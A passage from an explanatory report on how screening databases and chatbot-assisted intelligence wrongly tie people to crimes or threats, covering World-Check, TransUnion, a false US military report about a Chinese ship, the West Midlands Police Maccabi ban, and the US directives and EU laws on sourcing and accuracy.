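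The desk drawer is a poor comparison for this kind of database because a letter stays in a drawer until its writer decides to send it, whereas TransUnion would send its warning as soon as a business paid for a report. The majority's argument about proof was stronger. The claim covered 46 months, and the lawyers could have contacted the 6,332 people and tried to show that businesses had received their reports in the other 39 months, but they did not.

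The decision makes it hard for people to recover damages, because they have to show that somebody else saw the false warning, and they usually have no easy way to find out. The ruling concerns a private company and federal courts, so it does not settle what an intelligence agency owes to someone it has wrongly tied to terrorism when the error stays in its own files.

### Getting off the list

British libel law worked for the mosque, and Patrick expects that most people wrongly listed as terrorists could meet its test of serious harm, because the database exists to warn businesses away from the people it lists. But the process is slow, and the mosque's settlement came more than two years after it lost its account. Damages from the provider also do not oblige any bank to take the customer back.

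Data protection law should be cheaper to use. In Britain, people can ask a company for the information it holds about them and have errors corrected. RPC's *Take 10* (2026) explains that since 19 June 2026 every organisation that controls personal data has also needed a process for handling complaints. People will generally have to complain to the organisation before they go to the regulator, Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up 8 June 2026* (2026) notes. Another change favours companies, which now have to make only a "reasonable and proportionate" search when someone asks for their data, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *Technology Briefing* (2026). These rights belong to individuals, so they would not have helped the charity that runs the mosque.

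Two recent cases against Refinitiv, the LSEG company that operates World-Check, show how hard the law is to use. In the first, two grandchildren of Serbian politicians, aged eight and 17, sued because World-Check listed them as relatives of politically exposed people. The family ties were real, but the children argued that a database of financial risks should not include them. Refinitiv settled on the first day of the trial in April 2026 and agreed to remove the profiles, as Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up 27 April 2026* (2026) reported. O’Donoghue, in *Refinitiv to delete politicians’ grandchildren from its World-Check database*, reports that it agreed to remove four children's profiles. Because the case settled, it produced no ruling for anyone else to rely on.

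In the second case, a man named Tian wanted Refinitiv to reveal who had created and updated his entry. He lost in June 2026 because he had not served his claim within the four-month limit. 5RB's *Judgment in Tian v Refinitiv Ltd* reports that the judge also refused to let him remain anonymous, reasoning that most court cases threaten somebody's reputation and open justice usually comes first. That rule is reasonable for courts in general, but it means that someone who sues to get off a confidential database makes the listing public.

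Another British case may change what people can recover for a false listing. In July 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled for Dale Vince, a green energy entrepreneur whose photograph the *Daily Mail* had printed beside a misleading headline. Simkins' *Headline news* (2026) explains that a person can now recover damages for unfair use of personal data in part of an article, even if the article as a whole is not defamatory. The same reasoning might help someone whose profile repeats an accusation from a news story but omits the response printed in the same story.

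The UK Supreme Court could, however, limit compensation. In October 2026 it heard the pension administrator Equiniti argue that trivial data breaches should not lead to compensation. The company had sent the benefit statements of more than 400 police officers to old addresses, according to Law360's *Equiniti Says Police Data Claims Too Trivial To Merit Damages*. If the judges agree with Equiniti, people who cannot prove that a false entry harmed them could go without compensation, much like the 6,332 Americans.

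US consumer-reporting law was in some ways the best suited to this problem, because people can claim $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation without proving financial loss. Many such claims together can make careless matching expensive, but *Ramirez* removed much of that pressure in the federal courts.

### When software does the screening

The Serbian children's lawyers also relied on Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation, which restricts significant decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. According to Beaver's *Refinitiv Settles Children's World-Check Privacy Claim* (2026), the case would have been the first trial to apply data protection law to a database of this kind. A judgment might have clarified who is responsible when a bank's software rejects someone because of another company's profile. Comsure's *Refinitiv to delete politicians’ [PEP] grandchildren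 from its World-Check database* (2026) mentions a separate Article 22 case against Refinitiv that was due for trial in June.

The question matters more as language models take on screening work. GPT-4o's results on sanctions data suggest that such models could prevent some of these errors. Comparing dates of birth would have cleared Cortez, and either a language model or a very simple program could have done that.

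The mosque's problem is harder to solve with automation. A model could read every old newspaper story about Finsbury Park correctly, extract only ties that the stories state, link each one to its source, and still produce the profile that Thomson Reuters had to withdraw. To avoid this, it would also need to look for later news and recognise that the organisation had changed. Planted news is another danger. Tom Keatinge, a financial crime expert quoted in RUSI's *Britain's banks accused of using ‘sinister blacklists’* (2023), warned that screening services can flag people because of inaccurate stories and that "bad actors could try to exploit" this. Someone could cut a rival off from the banks by getting a story into a source that the database draws on.

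## Two false intelligence reports written with chatbots

The errors at World-Check and TransUnion were stored in databases, where a court could at least examine them. In two more recent cases, one known from press reports and the other from official inquiries, a chatbot produced a false connection and officials passed it on as intelligence. Neither case involved a stored graph, but each false connection can be written as a triple: (Chinese ship, carries, nuclear weapons components) and (Maccabi Tel Aviv, played, West Ham United). In both cases, readers could no longer tell where the connection had come from.

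### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

*AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* (Menon, 2026) summarises CNN's account for Gulf News. The original intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to examine intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly tied the cargo to a nuclear weapons programme. The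 analyst then had AI rewrite the finding as a standard intelligence report, which went out through military channels.

This looks like an inferred tie, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that any single source stated it. The manifest and the intercepts could all have been genuine and the conclusion still wrong, just as every tie of the merged Tomas Eddrup was true. Mixing the sources also made the conclusion harder to check, because people without the right clearance could not see the intercepts. Those who knew intercepts were involved might also have trusted the conclusion more.

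All the important details come from four anonymous sources, who told CNN that the military had moved towards an operation. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the cargo posed any threat, so outsiders cannot check the claim that the chatbot was wrong. CNN also did not establish which chatbot the analyst had used, or whether it was commercial or built for the government.

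US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had not yet answered questions about the episode when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The press accounts of 18 and 19 September contain no official confirmation.

The accounts also differ on who found the error. Menon writes that officials examined the intelligence more closely and discovered that AI had helped produce it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with the discovery. Which is right matters because a reviewer catching someone else's mistake is better evidence that the checks work than an author catching their own.

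Many other people could now produce a report like this one. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, released a strategy to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models at all classification levels. According to The Jerusalem Post, US officials told CNN that different parts of the government were using different tools under different orders and safety standards.

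### A football match that never took place

The second case is much better documented. On 6 November 2025, Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham, with no Maccabi supporters in the stadium. In her statement *West Midlands Police*, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the House of Commons that Birmingham City Council had barred them on the advice of a safety advisory group, which had acted on a recommendation from West Midlands Police. Such groups bring together the council, the police and others to advise on safety at events.

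The group decided on 16 October that no away fans should attend. After heavy public criticism, its chair asked the police for a written report of their intelligence so that the group could reconsider the decision on 24 October. The report listed Maccabi's most recent match in the UK as one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs had played no such match.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford (2026), told MPs in a letter how it got there. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to research when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The manager emailed Copilot's answer the same day to the silver commander, the officer responsible for tactics, whose plan for the upcoming match then included it. On 17 September the manager repeated it at the first meeting of the gold group, which set the strategy. The false match then went into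 the 23 October report for the safety advisory group.

In those seven weeks, ordinary police work should have exposed the mistake. In the chief inspector of constabulary's interim findings, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) notes that forces usually consult others that have policed the visiting club's fans. If the planners believed that Maccabi had played West Ham in 2023, the police in London were the obvious people to ask. But the force spoke only to the Dutch police, who had dealt with serious disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

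The false match did not cause the original ban, though. Cooke reviewed recordings of the police briefings on 7 and 16 October and found that the first was largely accurate and the second had none of the errors in the written report. He adds that the commanders would still have had those errors in mind when they made their recommendation. The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, writes in IOPC (2026) that the report of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, but that can only be true of the decision to keep it.

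### The other errors in the report

The invented match got most of the publicity, but it was one of eight inaccuracies Cooke listed. The other seven concerned Amsterdam, and most of them made the Maccabi fans look more dangerous than the evidence supported.

| What the police report stated | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in 2023 | There was no such match |
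| 5,000 officers were on duty in Amsterdam | Dutch commanders gave inspectors a figure of 1,200; the force's own records had about 2,000 |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| They tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
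| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Apparently, members of a pro-Palestinian group threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The claim about the river reverses attacker and victim. A co-occurrence network would look the same either way, but a knowledge graph would record the victim as the attacker.

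Cooke traced only the match to Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a House of Commons inquiry report, cites confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Some of the Amsterdam claims were already in a letter the police sent to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the decision. Nobody has published a full list of what came from Copilot.

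At least one error was human. Guildford told MPs that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers to the force, but were referring to a match that Israel's national team played in Paris. If they are right, somebody in Birmingham attached a fact about one event to another, much as OPERA's software did when it wrongly merged two events.

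### How the chatbot disappeared from view

A reader who sees an answer in a chat window knows that a machine wrote it and can decide how far to trust it. The analyst in the ship case removed that clue by having AI turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Military readers are used to acting on such reports, in which a trained person has normally weighed the sources. The press accounts do not establish whether this report carried a note about AI, but officials apparently learned of the chatbot only when they looked more closely, so any note must have been easy to miss.

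In Birmingham, people removed the clue themselves by passing the answer along. Copilot's output appeared in an email from the intelligence manager, then in a commander's plan, then in a colleague's remarks at a meeting, and finally in an official report. The apparent source became more authoritative each time, although nobody had added evidence. Cooke found that some of the report's material had never gone through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it.

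When MPs asked the chief constable, Guildford, on 1 December where the match had come from, he blamed "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search was responsible. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. The force's football officer had in fact run a Google search as well. Guildford writes that he learned on 9 January that the manager had used Copilot four months earlier. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since others in the force knew by 6 January.

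Analysts can use a chatbot without losing provenance. The force could eventually date the Copilot search and follow its result from one document to the next. But Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said in their video meeting with the force on 1 October. Nobody recorded it, and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email eight days later. If the intelligence manager had saved the question, Copilot's answer and any web pages it cited, and sent them with the result, the commanders would have had a better record of the search than of the Dutch meeting, which was their most important interview.

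### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It can lead people to act on a wrong answer they could have checked, or to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. It is a plausible explanation for both cases, but nobody has shown that it caused either.

Cooke blamed the police's mistakes on a different tendency, confirmation bias, which means favouring information that fits what one already believes. The Home Affairs Committee agreed. Confirmation bias explains the claims about Amsterdam well, because they supported the view that Maccabi's fans were unusually dangerous. It explains the mistake about the West Ham match less well, because that sentence contained nothing bad about anyone. The officers may have believed it because software had produced it or a colleague had sent it, or they may not have thought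 about it. In the ship case, both biases could have contributed, because officers fighting Iran had reason to be alert to a shipment of nuclear components.

These incidents cannot show how often analysts miss a chatbot's errors. The public knows about both because somebody eventually noticed the errors, and a false report that nobody questioned would not be known to be false.

The SmartBook study offers some indirect evidence. Its analysts checked sources less as they got used to the tool, and most trusted it even though many of its sentences were poorly supported. Even the researchers printed the summary of the Dnipro missile strike as a good example without mentioning its error about Tymoshenko.

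Researchers could measure the problem by planting false connections in reports and counting how many each analyst catches. To separate automation bias from ordinary carelessness, they would have to tell some analysts that a machine wrote the report and others that a colleague did. The reports should also include some claims that analysts are inclined to believe and some that they are not.

### Would people have done better without a chatbot?

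The Birmingham report would probably have been misleading even without Copilot, because officers exaggerated, mixed up events, discarded notes and skipped their own intelligence staff. The people who were supposed to question them did little better. The Home Affairs Committee found that the safety advisory group had not challenged the police enough, even though the events in Amsterdam were on public record. Simon Foster, the elected police and crime commissioner, told MPs that he was "satisfied" with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence. In the same session, he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted that intelligence.

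Banning chatbots alone would therefore have left a force with most of these problems. But Copilot added a match that never took place, with a date and a competition, which the officers would have been unlikely to make up themselves. Such details make a claim look researched, though they also make it easy to disprove if someone looks up the fixture.

Defenders of AI in intelligence work can also point out that checking stopped the boarding, which is somewhat reassuring. But if the anonymous sources are right, the check came after the report had spread across the military, when a boarding party was getting ready or aircraft were already flying. The public does not know what made officials look again. An imminent confrontation with China is a strong reason to reread a report, and officials have no such reason to reread most reports.

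In Birmingham, the public challenge to the Amsterdam claims came too late. The *Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about some of them and published the police's denials on 23 November, 17 days after the match.

### Who paid

The report's errors most directly harmed the Maccabi supporters who wanted to attend, although the ban might well have gone ahead with an accurate report. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played any part in the police's recommendation, but many Jewish residents of Birmingham told the Home Affairs Committee that they felt badly let down by the ban and by the force's failure to consult them before recommending it. Policing the match cost an estimated £2 million even without the away fans.

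Guildford effectively lost his job. Mahmood said on 14 January that she had no confidence in him but could not sack him, westmidlands.news reported, and he had retired by 16 January. His temporary successor, Scott Green, suspended Copilot across the force, according to The JC's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*. Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) reported that it was still suspended in early March. In its final report in September, the inspectorate called for quality checks on intelligence produced with the help of AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

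The watchdog announced in August that it was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and a member of staff. It saw signs of possible gross misconduct by Guildford, one of the officers and the staff member. According to the IOPC, the staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The officer who led the work on the report allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings against any of them.

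That division of blame seems reasonable. The person who used Copilot was best placed to warn others where the answer came from, but everyone who repeated it as police intelligence could also have asked. Menon mentions no consequences for the analyst in the ship case or for anyone who passed that report on.

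## What analytic standards and AI laws require, and of whom

American intelligence analysts had written rules on sources and uncertainty long before chatbots. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies, issued the current versions of the two main directives in January 2015. The directives do not bind British police, but under similar rules somebody in Birmingham would have had to name a source for the West Ham match. They leave a large gap because they apply to finished reports but not to the graphs and databases that analysts search while writing them.

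### Two directives applied to one tie

Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain how uncertain their main judgments are, and separate the information they received from their own assumptions and conclusions.

Suppose software extracts the tie (Ilse Varnholt, met, Tomas Eddrup) from the invented newspaper sentence, and an analyst infers that Eddrup has dealings with her company, Harrowmere Shipping. To follow the directive, the analyst would write that a newspaper reported a meeting, and then state the dealings separately as a judgment. The analyst should also mention anything that makes the newspaper more or less believable, such as whether its reporter was in a position to know, and consider other explanations. For example, a customs inspector might meet a shipping director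 to arrange an inspection.

The directive prescribes seven ranges of likelihood, each with its own wording. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" means 80–95% and "almost certain" means 95–99%. Confidence is separate and depends on the amount and quality of the analyst's evidence. An analyst may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them. But the directive never defined the confidence levels, and agencies use them inconsistently, according to a research note from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff.

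A program's own score is neither a likelihood nor a confidence level in this sense. The Lincoln Laboratory's scores, for example, cover only whether the sentence implies the tie. They leave out whether this is the right Tomas Eddrup and whether the newspaper was correct. Suppose the probabilities are 96% that the software understood the sentence, 90% that it found the right man and 80% that the report is true. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is:

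- 0.96 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 69%

The analyst should therefore call the meeting "likely". Someone who copied the program's 96% into the report would have called it "almost certain". *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) describes tools that researchers are building to show analysts how uncertain a model is. These tools could make this mistake more common unless they explain what the number covers.

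Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a report to include an endnote for each source that a judgment depends on. The endnote must identify who produced the source, when, and where a reader can find it. The analyst should cite the most original source available in usable form, for example the local paper that broke a story rather than a reprint. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of which sources support or contradict each other. If a source could change or disappear, as a web page can, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year.

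In an emergency, an agency may issue a report without full sourcing and reissue it within 30 days. The exception is reasonable, but 30 days would have been far too late in the case of the Chinese ship.

Under the directive, a database is a product only if an agency has reviewed or validated it, shared it with outsiders, and put its type on an official list. An analyst's working graph would not normally qualify. The sourcing duty therefore begins when a tie reaches a report, and by then the software may have discarded the passage that the analyst needs to cite.

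### What ODNI added for AI

In December 2024, ODNI updated a more detailed standard on citing open-source and commercial data to cover AI tools for the first time. According to a guide by Pangea Research, analysts must cite an AI tool much as they would a human source, with enough detail for readers to judge its output. For a language model, this includes the version and the prompt. If a data company did not originate the information it sells, the citation should identify who did and what the company changed. An analyst who cited World-Check's profile of the Finsbury Park mosque this way would have had to mention the old press reports behind it.

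The guide adds that internal research databases need good records about their contents but not full citations, so the gap for working graphs remains. Federal News Network reports that the standard also tells agencies to limit the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data, which seems to include any graph that nobody has checked.

ODNI's directive on AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as Directive 505, followed in January 2025. Staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI and must be able to challenge and reject what it produces. Agencies must audit their systems periodically and list their models in a register. They must keep data traceable from input to output "to the maximum extent practicable". They must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless security or operational reasons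 prevent it.

The readers of the ship report apparently lacked or missed such a notice. But US Special Operations Command, where the analyst used the chatbot, is not one of the 18 agencies, so it is unclear whether the directive applied. Most of the directive also does not apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who pasted newspaper articles into a free chatbot might therefore avoid the audit and the watermark, although the older rules on sources would still apply to the report.

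A July 2026 copy of the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, an index of published directives, lists no replacement for Directives 203 and 206 and no later directive on AI. Amendments have changed Directive 203 only slightly. The latest amendment requires annual training in the directive's standards.

### The case for moving faster

The US defense department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), set different priorities in the strategy that Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. The strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, because models improve quickly and staff should not have to work with old ones. It also expects people to find faults sooner by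 using the tools and reporting back within days. A board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles.

The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, made a similar argument that summer, saying that a risk-free approach to emerging technology "doesn't exist" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

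Slow analysis can do harm. Before the September 11 attacks, the CIA had the name of a future hijacker and was slow to pass it on. Newer models also make fewer extraction errors, so refusing to update older ones would preserve old mistakes. But learning from use works only when users find out that they were wrong. An analyst who reads a false connection in the graph may never find out, whereas a soldier notices immediately when software crashes.

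Monthly updates also make accuracy figures outdated. If an agency measures a model's precision in March and replaces the model in April, it has to measure again, because the new model may merge people whom the old one kept separate. Checking 100 ties against their sources would take a day or two, so the need to remeasure is no reason to avoid updates. However, the strategy requires monthly reports on speed but sets no target for how often a tool may be wrong.

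In June, President Trump extended the push for speed to all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes commanders and agency heads accountable for how their staff use AI and calls for standard methods of testing it. It also cancels a 2024 Biden administration memorandum. Under Directive 505, agencies were to adopt the list of restricted uses and minimum safeguards that accompanied that memorandum, so part of the directive now refers to cancelled rules. The new memorandum ordered a replacement policy by early September.

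Critics and supporters disagree about how much this matters. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the old framework listed concrete steps and the new memorandum has none. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz sees more continuity than change, because both administrations wanted humans in the chain of command to stay responsible, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy.

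Horowitz is right about the principle, but accountability for a false tie depends on someone being able to trace it. A commander responsible for a report can do little about an error whose source can no longer be found.

### Proposals for analysts and their readers

Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, argued in the June 2026 issue of the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* that current rules do not cover how to validate an AI's judgments or audit its influence. She writes that AI now helps to frame problems and suggest explanations, and that its confident prose can lead analysts to give its output too much weight.

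She proposes that reports separate what AI contributed from what people did, and describe the prompts. She also says agencies should require dissent, for example by assigning someone to argue the opposite case. They should use several models alongside human judgment, so that analysts do not all converge on the same answer. They should also teach analysts about the tools' weaknesses, keep audit logs, and review cases in which AI contributed to a mistake.

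Labels and prompts would have helped in both chatbot cases, where readers could not tell that software had produced the claim. The case for using several models is weaker, because two programs that read the same articles can both merge the two men named Tomas Eddrup, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. The effect of training may also fade, since SmartBook's users checked its sources less as they became familiar with it. Pfaff reports no trials of her proposals.

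*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports seven months of research by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, on the officials who read intelligence. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation requested the study, which covered British agencies and departments. Officials' technical knowledge varied greatly, and they trusted AI-assisted intelligence more when sources that did not use AI supported it (summarised in Digital Watch's *The Alan Turing Institute stresses AI’s vital role in UK national security*). That is a good habit as long as those sources are independent of the text the software processed. The study recommends that the head of the profession of intelligence assessment write guidance on communicating the uncertainty in AI-assisted intelligence.

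The Belfer Center (2024), a Harvard research centre, suggested that Directive 203 might need re-examining to account for AI tools. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* reports that CIA analysts are still experimenting with ways to validate and cite AI-assisted findings.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. This leaves out most of the systems an intelligence agency would use. If a police force starts using one of these systems against ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use.

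For police, the strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal would have classed as high-risk any software that searches large datasets for "hidden relationships" between people in criminal investigations, which describes a knowledge graph almost exactly. The final Act dropped that category but kept software that profiles people during an investigation or assesses how reliable evidence is. A tool that ranks suspects by their position in a network would probably count as profiling, while one that only finds names and places in documents might not.

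The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, build in automatic logs and state how accurate the system is. The Act sets no general minimum score like the F1 of 92% suggested for extracted networks. A police force that uses the system must assign trained people to oversee it and keep the logs for at least six months. An organisation that adapts someone else's system for a high-risk purpose takes on the developer's duties as well, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). A force that adapted a general language model to profile suspects therefore could not pass all responsibility back to the model's maker.

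None of these high-risk duties is in force yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The duties did not change. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU only gained time. People whom police software wrongly ties to a crime will wait another 16 months for these protections. The rest of the Act takes effect in stages until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

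### Accuracy in police files

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 already covers many of the same issues. It requires police to keep personal data accurate, and to correct or erase wrong data without delay. As far as possible, they must distinguish suspects from victims, witnesses and mere contacts, and facts from personal assessments. They must set dates for deleting data or reviewing whether they still need it. If they find they have sent wrong data to another agency, they must tell that agency.

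These rules suit knowledge graphs well. Under them, a police database should not show Eddrup as a suspect merely because he has a tie to one, or show an inferred tie as a fact. The rules apply whether or not the software counts as high-risk, and even if police used no AI. British police follow a domestic version of them.

However, the directive also excludes national security, and it protects only identifiable people. Nobody was named in the claims that Maccabi fans had attacked taxi drivers and thrown people into a river, so data protection law would have given the fans little protection.

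The table shows who holds the main duties.

| | US intelligence agencies | Police in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Mainly what the contract requires | From December 2027, for high-risk systems: risk management, logs and a stated level of accuracy |
| Agency | Audits, a register of models, training, and procedures for correcting personal data | Already: accurate data, review dates and corrections to recipients. From December 2027: trained overseers and stored logs |
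| Analyst | Describes sources and uncertainty, separates fact from judgment, and answers for work done with AI | Follows the force's procedures, while the force answers in law |
| Wrongly tied person | Cannot enforce the directives | Can ask for access and correction, sometimes only through a regulator |

### When the file is secret

People in the EU can ask what data the police hold about them and have mistakes corrected. To protect an investigation, the police may refuse to confirm that a file exists. The person can then ask an independent regulator to check it, but the regulator may reply only that it has checked.

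A Belgian man received such a reply after the authorities refused him a security clearance because he had attended ten demonstrations. In the 2023 case *Ligue des droits humains*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people must be able to challenge the regulator's conclusion in court. This is an improvement, but they may still have to argue against evidence they have not seen.

The options in the United States are narrower. Directive 203 requires agencies to have procedures for correcting errors in personal data, but an agency first has to notice the error. The directive's complaints official handles concerns about bias or poor standards from analysts, not from the people described in reports. The Privacy Act lets citizens and permanent residents ask for corrections, but agencies such as the CIA can exempt many of their files. The June 2026 memorandum states that it creates no rights enforceable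 in court.

According to ODNI, foreigners in certain countries can also complain through a public authority at home about how US agencies handled data transferred from those countries. The scheme covers only signals intelligence, so it would not help someone whose name came from a newspaper. The official reply does not reveal whether the agencies had collected anything about the person who complained.

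Lawsuits can succeed, but they take years. In 2004 an FBI agent ticked the wrong boxes on a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the US no-fly list. She sued in 2006. The agent discovered his mistake in 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath, and a federal judge ruled for her in January 2014. Ibrahim knew something was wrong because police had arrested her at an airport, but someone who is merely ranked 19th on an analyst's list may never have a reason to sue.

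### A record for one tie

People outside the agency can rarely correct such a file, so most of the protection has to come from what the agency stores with each tie. The table applies the rules to an example record for the meeting between Varnholt and Eddrup. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | The full sentence, including her denial, with a saved copy of the article | Directive 206 |
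| Date | Meeting on 3 March 2026, article published on 5 March | Directive 206 |
| Extraction method | Stated tie. Name and version of the model, with the prompt. 85 of 100 sampled ties were correct | ODNI's 2024 standard |
| Identity | Matched on name, job and city. No date of birth. A lorry driver has the same name | Police accuracy rules |
| Likelihood | Likely that they met | Directive 203 |
| Confidence | Low, because the newspaper relied on one unnamed official | Directive 203 |
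| Independent sources | One. Eleven other websites reprinted the story | Directive 206 |
| Reviewer | Name of the analyst who read the article, and the date. Removed a false tie, "paid" | Directive 505's rule on accountability |
| Expiry | Delete or review by 5 March 2027 | EU police data law |

The identity entry matters as much as the passage, because an accurate sentence can be about the wrong person. Recording reprints separately keeps analysts from counting twelve websites as twelve independent sources. An inferred tie would need one more entry listing the stated ties behind it, so that an analyst who deletes one of them knows to reconsider the conclusion.

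Software can fill in the passage, publication date and model version automatically, but review takes a person's time. At five minutes per tie, one person would need about 65 working years to review the 1.37 million ties in the Polish press graph. Reviewing the roughly 400 ties of the people in a top-20 list would take about 33 hours. Agencies could therefore store the automatic entries for every tie and require a reviewer to check a tie before it enters a report, a watchlist or a ranking that someone will act on.

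Researchers have tested parts of this record. Links to passages are useful but not enough, since in SmartBook's test the cited passages fully supported only about 69% of its sentences. In the Polish test, having the model check its own ties against the articles raised precision from 56% to 72%. Matching people by context worked well on fairly easy company news. Programs that group duplicate reports have removed many repeats, but they cannot determine whether the remaining story is true.

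There is much less evidence for the other safeguards. Neither the directives nor Pfaff's article cites a trial in which AI labels, audit logs, a named reviewer or an expiry date led analysts to accept fewer false ties. An agency could test these safeguards by adapting the planted-error test suggested for chatbot reports and giving the safeguards to only some of its analysts.

Expiry dates seem worth adopting even before such a trial, because they take little effort and address an error that better extraction cannot fix. A review date on the Finsbury Park profile would have given someone a reason to recheck it after the mosque's management changed.
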